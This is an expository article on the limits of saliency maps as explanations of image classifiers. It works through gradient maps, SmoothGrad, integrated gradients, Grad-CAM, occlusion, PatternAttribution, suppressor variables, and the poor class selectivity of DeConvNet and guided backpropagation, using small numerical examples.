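# Limits of saliency maps as explanations of deep networks

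## What a saliency map is and how it is computed

A saliency map is a picture that scores each element of a neural network's input, usually a pixel, by its importance to one output of the network. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "Pomeranian". The map for that label has the same shape as the photograph and is bright where the pixels supposedly mattered. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several other names, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map.

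People make saliency maps because deep networks are hard to interpret. As Bau (2024) explains in *Salience Maps*, a set of teaching notes, a network's computation is long and difficult to follow, and it starts from single pixels, which mean little on their own. A saliency map summarizes that computation in one image that anyone can look at. Whether the image shows what the network uses depends on where the scores come from.

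### The classifier and its derivatives

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier that was typical of its time. It takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The first five layers are convolutional. Each slides a set of small learned filters over its input (96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer) and produces a grid of numbers for each filter, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, then replace negative numbers with zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layers combine the results into one score per class, called a logit. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

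A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, which is a reason to explain its logit instead. Below, S(x) is that logit, x is the image, and xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the image.

Training sets the filters and other weights. For each labelled image, the training program measures the network's error, computes the derivative of that error with respect to every weight, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It computes these derivatives by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards and finds them all in one backward pass. Backpropagation can also start from a class score and, with the weights fixed, continue back to the pixels, which gives the derivative of that score with respect to every number in the image. Most saliency maps start from these derivatives. At a ReLU,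 the derivative passes through unchanged if the unit's input on the forward pass was positive, and becomes zero otherwise. Two other well-known methods, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, change this rule.

### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The gradient map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a classifier simple enough to need no map, a linear one, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight says how important the pixel is to the class. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. So the map is

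Mᵢ(x) = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

with the derivative taken at the image itself. A colour pixel has three such values, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. They also offered a second reading: bright pixels are the ones that need to change least to move the score most.

They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent the pixels do. With an added colour-segmentation step, the maps let a network trained only on image labels draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was also trained on object locations.

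Gradient maps look speckled, however. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative jumps about over tiny distances. They shifted an image by an amount no human could see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot along the way, although the network kept giving the correct label. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps:

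SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x + noise)

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging signed derivatives estimates the gradient of a blurred version of S. SmoothGrad therefore measures much the same thing as the plain gradient map, but over a slightly wider neighborhood of the input.

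### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in an input would change the output. People who look at a saliency map often want to know the input's contribution instead, which is how much of the output it accounts for. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments that grow into a final capital of 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns more in the second investment. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

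To get from derivatives to contributions in a linear model, multiply each by its input. Doing the same in a deep network gives the map known as gradient times input:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order approximation to the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope at the image stays constant as the input shrinks to zero, as it does in a linear model.

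A network with one input and one ReLU can saturate, meaning that its output stops changing as its input grows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0, the ReLU receives 1 and f is 0. As x increases to 1, f rises to 1. Beyond x = 1, the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs zero, so f stays at 1.

At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient map gives x a score of 0, and gradient times input also gives 0. SmoothGrad barely helps. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, a fifth of the distance from 0 to 2, fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred lands on the sloping part, so the average slope is about 0.006. These scores are right about sensitivity, since a small change in x doesn't change the output, but they are badly off about contribution, because x is the only input and the output would have been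 0 at x = 0.

### Integrated gradients, completeness and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to handle such cases. The method needs a second input to compare with, the baseline x′, which for images is often a plain black picture. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the derivative over all the points on the way, and multiplies the average by how far the input has moved:

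IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. Integrated gradients therefore gives x a score of ½ × 2 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

That agreement is no accident of the example. Let g(α) be the network's score a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum, over all inputs, of the derivative for that input times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrate from 0 to 1. One side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is S(x) − S(x′), and the other becomes the sum of the integrated-gradients scores. Hence

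Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

This property, called completeness, means that the scores add up to the output, or to its difference from the output at the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that completeness makes it reasonable to call a score a share, because the scores account for the entire change. An attribution, in this sense, divides an output's value among the input elements, and some of the shares may be negative. For a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues added up the shares for one molecule and reported that pairs of atoms joined by a bond supplied 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs −3%. The scores in a gradient map can't be used this way because they are slopes, and their sum does not generally equal the output or its change from the baseline.

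A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues found is usually enough to come within 5% of its value. Completeness means the scores should add up to the difference in output, so if they do not, the program needs to use more points.

Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline, which can't be settled by calculation alone. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input. Against (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second, since only the second input differs from its baseline value. Both answers are complete, and each is correct for its own comparison. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that the network scores near zero and that carries no signal, which is why they use a black image.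 Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they chose an all-zero image, because zero is the background; for DNA, one of their choices was a set of shuffled copies of the sequence under study. They also observe that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

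### Grad-CAM and occlusion

The maps so far score every pixel. Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, gives up that detail and stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to things like parts of objects but still keep a rough record of position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute it in two steps. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map and Z for the number of cells in it. First, average the derivative of the class score over all the cells, which gives each feature map a single weight:

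αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Then add up the feature maps according to their weights and discard whatever is negative:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the regions that count in favour of the class, since negative cells probably belong to other classes. In the networks they studied, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which software then enlarges to cover the photograph as a soft patch of colour. Developers still release variants of the method, such as *SVD-Fusion CAM* in November 2026.

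Occlusion uses no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded what the classifier did at each position. For a region R the score is

S(x) − S(x with R covered)

although Zeiler and Fergus themselves plotted the probability of the correct class and not the logit. In one of their pictures, covering a dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" collapse, and with the face hidden and a ball still in view the network answered "tennis ball". Occlusion is the simplest perturbation map, the family of saliency maps that people make by altering regions of the input and measuring how much the output changes. It is slow, since each position of the square takes a fresh run of the network, hundreds of them for one image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced very similar pictures for a photograph of a cat and a dog at a small fraction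 of the cost.

On the one-input example, occlusion with zero gives f(2) − f(0) = 1, which agrees with integrated gradients. The two methods can disagree when there are two inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, so occluding one at a time gives each a score of 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each a score of ½.

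### From the map to what the network uses

Which of these is right about the two inputs depends on what it means for a network to use a feature. Here we say that a network uses a feature if realistic changes to that feature, with the rest held fixed, change its output. At the saturated point, changing either input alone between 0 and 1 leaves the output the same, but changing both together can change it. So the answer also depends on whether the feature is a pixel, a region, or something with a name, such as the dog's ears.

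Whether a network uses part of an image depends on the network's behaviour, not on where a person would look. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that the evidence a model relies on is internal and need not coincide with the region that human annotators marked. Use also differs from sensitivity and contribution. Sensitivity concerns changes that may be too small to turn one realistic picture into another, while contribution depends on comparison with a baseline, and a baseline such as a black rectangle is not a realistic alternative to a photograph. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish attribution from a feature's causal effect, which is the change in the prediction when the feature is altered by intervention; attributions measure such effects only under further assumptions about the data.

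A map's fidelity, or faithfulness, is the degree to which its scores match what the network uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) says an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

People routinely treat maps as if they met that standard. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the Grad-CAM heatmap as representing "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) concludes that the region highlighted by Grad-CAM is the evidence its sign-language classifier relies on. It bases this conclusion on a test in which deleting pixels in the order of the map's scores lowered the predicted class's probability about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random.

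Spelled out, the step from "the map is bright here" to "the network uses this" takes four premises.

1. The map depends on the weights the network learned and on the output under explanation. A picture that would look the same for an untrained network, or for "tennis ball" as for "Pomeranian", cannot reveal what this network uses to recognise a Pomeranian.
2. The map ignores whatever leaves the prediction unchanged. If some alteration makes no difference to what the network predicts, the explanation should not move either.
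3. High scores mark inputs whose change would alter the output. This premise carries most of the weight, since it ties the scores to use.
4. A reader can pass from a highlighted region to the right concept. A bright patch on a dog's face might reflect the eyes, the texture of the fur or the outline of the head, and the map only gives the place.

A method can satisfy some of these premises and fail others. For example, a map might track the weights closely and predict the effect of every deletion, but its reader could still name the wrong concept. The following sections test each premise, first on classifiers and then on agents, which are networks trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that earn reward.

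## Why a large gradient need not mark informative input

The gradient map is based on the idea that the inputs with the largest weights in a linear classifier matter most to the class. This idea can fail when inputs share noise, as an example with two inputs shows.

### Signal and distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, consider a model that has to recover a number y from two measurements. The first measurement is y plus an unrelated disturbance ε, and the second is the disturbance alone:

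x = (y + ε, ε)

They call the part of the data that varies with y, here (y, 0), the signal, and the rest, (ε, ε), the distractor. The weights that recover y are w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second measurement from the first cancels the disturbance:

w·x = (y + ε) − ε = y

If y = 3 and ε = 2, then x = (5, 2) and the output is 5 − 2 = 3. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so the gradient map scores both inputs 1, even though the second input alone carries no information about y.

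If the second sensor instead picks up the disturbance at a tenth of its strength, so that x = (y + ε, 0.1ε), the signal is unchanged but the weights must be (1, −10). The uninformative input then scores ten times as high as the informative one.

This argument started in brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) objected to reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task, and imagined a surgeon using such a map to decide where to cut. In one example, two classes of recordings differ on average in channel 1 but not in channel 2. Channel 1 correlates with the class label at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04. The best linear combination of the two correlates with the label at 0.92, with twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1. Haufe and colleagues call such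 weights filters because they partly serve to remove noise. A pattern, by contrast, records how strongly the signal appears in each channel. They proved that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, computable from the covariances of the data.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues carried patterns over to neural networks. They split the input into a part that moves with the output, a × (w·x), and a remainder, and choose the pattern a so that the remainder has no linear correlation with the output. In the example the output equals y, so the condition is

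cov[x − a y, y] = 0, which gives a = cov[x, y] / var[y]

Since y = w·x, the variance of y equals w·cov[x, y], and the formula becomes

a = cov[x, y] / (w·cov[x, y])

Let y have variance σ² and be independent of ε. The first input's covariance with y is cov[y + ε, y] = σ², and the second's is cov[ε, y] = 0, so cov[x, y] = (σ², 0). Its product with w is σ², and dividing cov[x, y] by that product gives a = (1, 0).

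PatternNet displays the estimated signal, which here is a × 3 = (3, 0). Taking that away from (5, 2) leaves (2, 2), exactly the distractor. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern and then by the output, which gives (1 × 1, −1 × 0) × 3 = (3, 0). All of the credit goes to the first input. (Covariances ignore added constants, so PatternAttribution also keeps its map when someone shifts every input by a fixed amount and adjusts the network to compensate.)

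Every neuron in a deep network has its own weight vector. Kindermans and colleagues compute a pattern for each neuron from training images, using the neuron's output as y. On the backward pass, PatternNet replaces the weights with these patterns, and PatternAttribution replaces them with the products of the weights and patterns. Because a ReLU treats positive and negative values differently, Kindermans and colleagues also built a version with separate patterns for when a neuron is active and when it is inactive.

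Kindermans and colleagues tested these methods on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, using 50,000 validation images that were not used to fit the patterns. In the first test, they subtracted the estimated signal from a single neuron's input and measured how well the best linear readout of the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict little. Treating the weights themselves as the signal, an assumption they attribute to DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, worked to some extent in the first convolutional layer but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The patterns removed far more of the information that predicts the output, and the two-part version was best in the final, fully connected layers.

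The patterns do best largely because their formula removes linear correlation, which is what the test measures. The weights' poor result is more interesting because it suggests that distractors occur in trained image networks, not just in two-input examples.

In the second test, which evaluated whole maps, Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the patches by total attribution. They then replaced the patches in that order with their average colour, one at each of 100 steps, until about a sixth of the image was gone. The predicted class's probability fell fastest, by a wide margin, when the two-part PatternAttribution set the order. It fell next fastest with what is in effect gradient times input, followed by attributions that treat the weights as the signal, the one-part pattern, and finally a random order.

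Surprisingly, the one-part pattern came second to last, even though it is exactly right in the two-input example. But this kind of test doesn't reward being right in that sense. If ε averages zero, replacing the second input by its average changes the output from 3 to 5, so a deletion test would count that input as important and lower PatternAttribution's score for assigning it no relevance. PatternAttribution's success on VGG-16 is decent evidence that its maps track what the network responds to, but weak evidence that they separate signal from distractor.

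### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call inputs like the second one suppressor variables. A suppressor improves a prediction although it has no association with the target itself. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the subject could act as suppressors in photographs.

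Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do in such cases. Their problem has two classes and two features. Only the first feature differs between the classes, but the two share correlated noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier's weights then have the ratio

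w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

In one illustration, Wilming and colleagues use variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The ratio is then −1.01, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight, in absolute value, than the only informative feature. They found that the gradient, integrated gradients and several methods outside the saliency-map family all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever c is not zero. Pixel flipping, a deletion test that researchers often use to judge maps, does the same. The linear pattern and a few related measures, all of which draw on the correlations in the data, give it a score of exactly zero.

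Suppose a lender scores applicants by income minus debt, where the two are unrelated and both bear on repayment. The weights are (1, −1), and debt is real evidence. A model that uses its second input only to cancel noise in the first can have the same weights. The two models are then the same function with the same gradient everywhere, and only the data differ. So no method that uses only the function and a single input can distinguish a weight that adds evidence from one that cancels noise.

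*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already proposed counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, which rules out suppressors. Haufe and colleagues now call this criterion the statistical association property and treat it as necessary but not sufficient. Even as a necessary condition, it seems too strict when features interact. If x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 at random and y is their product, the criterion would rule out both features because neither alone is associated with y, even though together they determine it.

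Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough, but show that looking at them together brings suppression back. In their example a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

Under the noise and 15% rate of diabetes that Martin and Haufe assume, a patient with a glucose reading of 140 has about a 93% probability of diabetes after eating 60 grams of carbohydrate but under 1% after eating 110, because the larger breakfast already explains the reading. A method that credits carbohydrate for its effect on the prediction therefore scores it as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects people. Martin and Haufe remove this effect by considering what carbohydrate would indicate about diabetes if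 someone set the glucose level by intervention instead of observing it. It would indicate nothing, so it gets a score of zero. But their method requires knowing which variables cause which, and that is hard to determine for the pixels of a photograph.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose a less demanding extension, PatternLocal, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. PatternLocal fits a linear approximation to the model around one input, then uses nearby training data to turn the approximation's weights into a pattern. They compute the pattern from the approximation's output rather than the true labels, because using the labels would explain the task instead of the model. On synthetic 64 by 64 images of block shapes in noise, PatternLocal generally placed its scores closer to the true shapes than other explanation methods did. When the shapes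 moved and rotated in correlated noise, though, simple edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that the method assumes the images are aligned with one another, which is true of brain scans but not of everyday photographs.

It is unclear how much suppression contributes to what people see in ordinary maps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark mostly on the dogs, with the same watermark on half of each class, and with no watermark. If suppression mattered much, the second group's maps should highlight the watermark more than the third's, because only the second group had learned to suppress it. All three groups' maps highlighted it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in that region's score, while the watermark's association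 with the class in training explained at most 3%.

Some of that highlighting may be correct, since the networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse on images that had one. But the first group depended on the watermark far more than the others, and the maps barely showed the difference. Clark and colleagues conclude that sharp, conspicuous structure in the test image drives the scores. If so, suppression is a sound objection in principle but accounts for only a small part of the maps' errors in practice, at least for the five methods they tried.

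### Informative or used

The model in the two-input example uses its second input, although that input is uninformative about y on its own. If the first input stays at 5 and the second changes from 2 to 1, the output changes from 3 to 4. This change is realistic, because the sensors would read (5, 1) if y were 4 and ε were 1. The gradient map correctly shows that the model uses the second input, while PatternAttribution's score of 0 wrongly implies that it does not.

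Haufe and colleagues think such examples cast doubt on the whole notion of a model "using a feature", because if the disturbance grows from 2 to 4, both measurements change, x becomes (7, 4), and the output is still 3. But that change in the world reaches both inputs, whereas the definition of use concerns a change in one input with the other held fixed. Both kinds of change can matter. If the second sensor's cable comes loose and the sensor reads 0, the output jumps to 5, and an engineer would want an explanation that had flagged this dependence.

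A parallel dispute concerns how Shapley values should treat unknown inputs. Shapley values divide an output among inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could become known. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing values for the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, as if by intervention. The observational alternative draws from the values that usually accompany the known ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the first option "true to the model", because it credits only features the model uses, and the second "true to the data", because it preserves the correlations among inputs.

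For x = (5, 2), with y and ε drawn from normal distributions of mean 0 and equal variance, the scores are:

| Method | First input | Second input | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | 1 | Sensitivity to a small change |
| Gradient times input; interventional Shapley values | 5 | −2 | Effect of replacing the input by its average, the other held fixed |
| Observational Shapley values | 2.75 | 0.25 | How far knowing the input moves the best guess of the output |
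| PatternAttribution | 3 | 0 | Share of the output that the input's signal carries |

The observational scores are based on the best guess of the output given the known inputs. Given only the first input, that guess is 2.5, since on average half of the 5 is y. Given only the second it is 0, and given both it is 3. The second input therefore adds nothing if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes last. Its score is the average, 0.25, so even the version that is true to the data gives a suppressor some credit.

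The last three rows each add up to 3, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one of them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither kind of Shapley value is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application, which seems correct for saliency maps too. The brain surgeon wants to know where the signal is, and the weights would mislead her. An engineer or auditor who asks what a network's output depends on wants the map to include the second input. Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods are meant to identify the features a model uses, but they object that people then draw conclusions about the data.

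A hiring model, for example, may have a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute as evidence of work performance, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from another input, much as the two-input model subtracts ε. In both cases, changing the attribute alone changes the output, so a faithful map will highlight the attribute. To find out which is happening, an auditor has to examine how the attribute relates to the other inputs in the data.

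## Maps that hardly change with the neuron being explained

The two-input model had a single output, so its map could only describe that output. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 class scores and many thousands of feature-map cells. Each of these is called a neuron here, and the user picks which one to explain. A map has neuron selectivity if it changes when the user picks a different neuron, as the first of the four premises requires. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested three related kinds of map for neuron selectivity and found little of it.

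### The backward pass as a network with two inputs

Zeiler and Fergus designed DeConvNet to show what excites a neuron inside a classifier. They run an image through the network, set every activation in the neuron's layer to zero except its own, and send that value back towards the pixels. They interpret the resulting picture as the pattern in the image that made the neuron fire.

Each kind of layer needs a rule for the backward pass. A convolutional layer uses the same filters, flipped. Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Its output doesn't include where that value came from, so the program records the position during the forward pass. These records are called pooling switches. At each ReLU, the program can also record a mask, which is 1 where the input was positive and 0 elsewhere.

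Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore treat the backward pass as a second network, φ†, with two inputs:

map = φ†(e, r)

The selector e has a 1 for the neuron the user wants explained and 0 for all others. The side information r consists of the masks and switches from the forward pass, so it stays the same whichever neuron the user picks.

Simonyan and colleagues had noticed that DeConvNet and the gradient map differ only at the ReLUs. Mahendran and Vedaldi added a hybrid, DeSaliNet, and named the gradient map SaliNet. Let z be a ReLU's input on the forward pass and s the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. The last column applies each rule to four ReLUs with z = (2, −1, 3, −2) and s = (5, 4, −3, −6).

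| Method | Signal the ReLU passes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map (SaliNet) | s if z > 0, otherwise 0 | (5, 0, −3, 0) |
| DeConvNet | max(s, 0) | (5, 4, 0, 0) |
| DeSaliNet | max(s, 0) if z > 0, otherwise 0 | (5, 0, 0, 0) |

Only the first rule computes a derivative. The third is also the rule of guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced.

The rules produce very different pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight combinations of ReLU and pooling rules on a photograph of a trilobite. The gradient map was a fuzzy patch. Discarding negative signals during the backward pass brought out the object's edges, the masks made the picture much sharper, and the switches helped only a little. DeSaliNet, which uses all three, gave the crispest pictures, which people understandably prefer.

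### Changing the neuron and keeping the image

In their main experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, the classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and kept the resulting r fixed. They tried three choices of e: the most active neuron, another neuron picked at random, and a mixture of all the neurons with random non-negative weights. They did this for all three methods, starting from both the last pooling layer and the class scores.

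The maps barely differed between neurons, especially when they started from the class scores. A random mix of 1,000 classes gave much the same image as the network's top class. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the output depends mainly on r, the information recorded during the forward pass, and that such maps describe individual neurons poorly.

They judged this by eye, from a few images, and reported no measure of how much the pictures differed. They also rescaled the values in each picture for display, which can hide differences in overall strength. So the experiment is strong evidence that the pictures look alike to a person, but weaker evidence that e has little effect on the underlying numbers.

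This result matters for DeConvNet because Zeiler and Fergus first search a large collection for the images that excite a neuron most, then apply DeConvNet to those images. One can learn a good deal about the neuron from these images alone, and r carries that information into the picture whatever e is. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus covered the part of a photograph that appeared in the picture, and activity in the feature map fell sharply. This is evidence that the picture shows the right location. But a neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only part of the image, and Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute most of the apparent localisation to this limited field of view. The architecture fixes the field of view before training, so another neuron at the same position would give a picture in the same place.

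(Methods that start from random noise and adjust it until a neuron fires strongly escape this problem, because the masks and switches change at every step.)

To measure how much information about the image r contains, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained further networks to reconstruct the input from the classifier's output plus some of the side information. With both masks and switches, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. These comparisons show that r contains a lot of information about the image, but they can't show how little the selector e matters, because none of them varies it.

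Mahendran and Vedaldi compare r to the phase in a Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. Replacing all the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image recognisable. Masks and switches likewise record where filters responded but not how strongly, and discarding negative signals on the way back keeps their sign right. When Mahendran and Vedaldi fed random positive numbers into DeConvNet and DeSaliNet in place of e, the results looked much like the image with random amplitudes.

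### How a map can show the object but not the class

Simonyan and colleagues had found that gradient maps for class scores locate objects fairly well, which seems hard to square with maps that ignore the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi confirmed the finding on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which annotators had marked the foreground object. They computed the map for the most active class score and gave it to GrabCut, a program that separates foreground from background. The measure was intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the area they cover together. With AlexNet the results, in percent, were:

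| Starting point for GrabCut | Intersection over union |
|---|---|
| SaliNet | 57.07 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.57 |
| DeConvNet | 48.26 |
| A fixed Gaussian blob, the same for every image | 46.27 |

An earlier system that used far more annotation scored 57.3. DeConvNet hardly improved on the blob and labelled fewer individual pixels correctly. The SaliNet and DeSaliNet maps did well overall, even though only 215 of the 445 object categories in the test were among the 1,000 classes AlexNet had learned. More than half of the categories therefore had no correct class score to explain.

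The last layer of the network explains how this can happen. Each class score is a weighted sum of the same neurons h₁, h₂ and so on, plus a constant, so its derivative is

∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ = Σₘ vₖₘ ∂hₘ/∂xᵢ

The class k affects the map only through the weights vₖₘ, since the derivatives of the neurons are the same for every class. A patch of empty sky that affects none of the neurons will be dark in every class's map, while a dog's face that affects most of them will be bright in nearly every map, except where the weights happen to cancel. The map therefore tends to highlight whatever the network's filters respond to, which in a typical photograph is the main object.

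A network with three pixels a, b and c shows what is lost. Let

h₁ = ReLU(10a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(10a + c)

and let the scores be h₁ − h₂ for class A and h₂ − h₁ for class B. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, the neurons are 13 and 11 and the scores are 2 and −2. The derivatives for A are (10, 1, 0) − (10, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1), and those for B are (0, −1, 1). The gradient map takes absolute values, so both classes get the map (0, 1, 1).

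Both maps correctly show which pixels affect the scores. Raising b changes both scores by the same amount in opposite directions, and a has no effect on either because the 10a cancels. An unchanged map can therefore be faithful, since two outputs can depend on exactly the same pixels. But the absolute value removes the direction of the effect, so a user might take a bright pixel b as evidence for class B when raising b lowers that class's score. Keeping the signs solves the problem here. In *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which deals with maps for time series, the signed maps for two competing classes are likewise expected to be nearly inverted copies of each other.

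Guided backpropagation does worse on the same network. For class A, the signals that reach the two ReLUs are 1 and −1. The rule discards the −1, so nothing cancels, and the map is (10, 1, 0). For class B it is (10, 0, 1). The two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Here the lack of selectivity does come with an error about what the network uses, because both maps give by far the highest score to a, the one pixel that neither class score uses. DeConvNet produces the same maps, since both ReLUs are active.

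### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Two years later, *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed mathematically that this also happens beyond small examples. The paper considers a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, with all weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0. It proves that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image whichever class the user picks, even though the network has learned nothing.

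To see why, take one small patch of the image and write its pixel values as a vector y. A filter w fires on the patch if w·y > 0. On the way back, each filter that fired adds a copy of itself to the map at that patch, multiplied by the weight v that connects it to the class score. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive v, so the patch of the map is proportional to

Σ max(v, 0) × w × [w·y > 0]

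where the sum runs over the filters and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Since the v are independent of the filters and max(v, 0) has a positive average, these weights only change the overall scale. That leaves the average of the filters that fired. Split each filter into a part along y and a part at right angles to it. Firing requires the part along y to be positive and puts no condition on the rest, so the parts at right angles point in all directions and average out. If the weights have standard deviation c, the average is

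E[w × [w·y > 0]] = (c / √(2π)) × y / ‖y‖

This is the patch itself, rescaled. If all patches have about the same norm ‖y‖, reassembling the rescaled patches gives roughly the original image.

The same calculation shows why the other two methods behave differently. The gradient map also keeps negative v, so the positive and negative copies average to zero and only noise remains. DeConvNet keeps only positive v but includes filters that did not fire, and because the average over all filters is zero, it also gives noise. With max pooling, however, the switches mostly select positions where a filter did fire, so DeConvNet recovers the image too, though less exactly. This fits the observation in *Striving for Simplicity* that DeConvNet fails completely without switches, while guided backpropagation works equally well with or without them.

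Small filters make the recovery practical. Nie and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a layer of 70,000 neurons each connected to the whole image.

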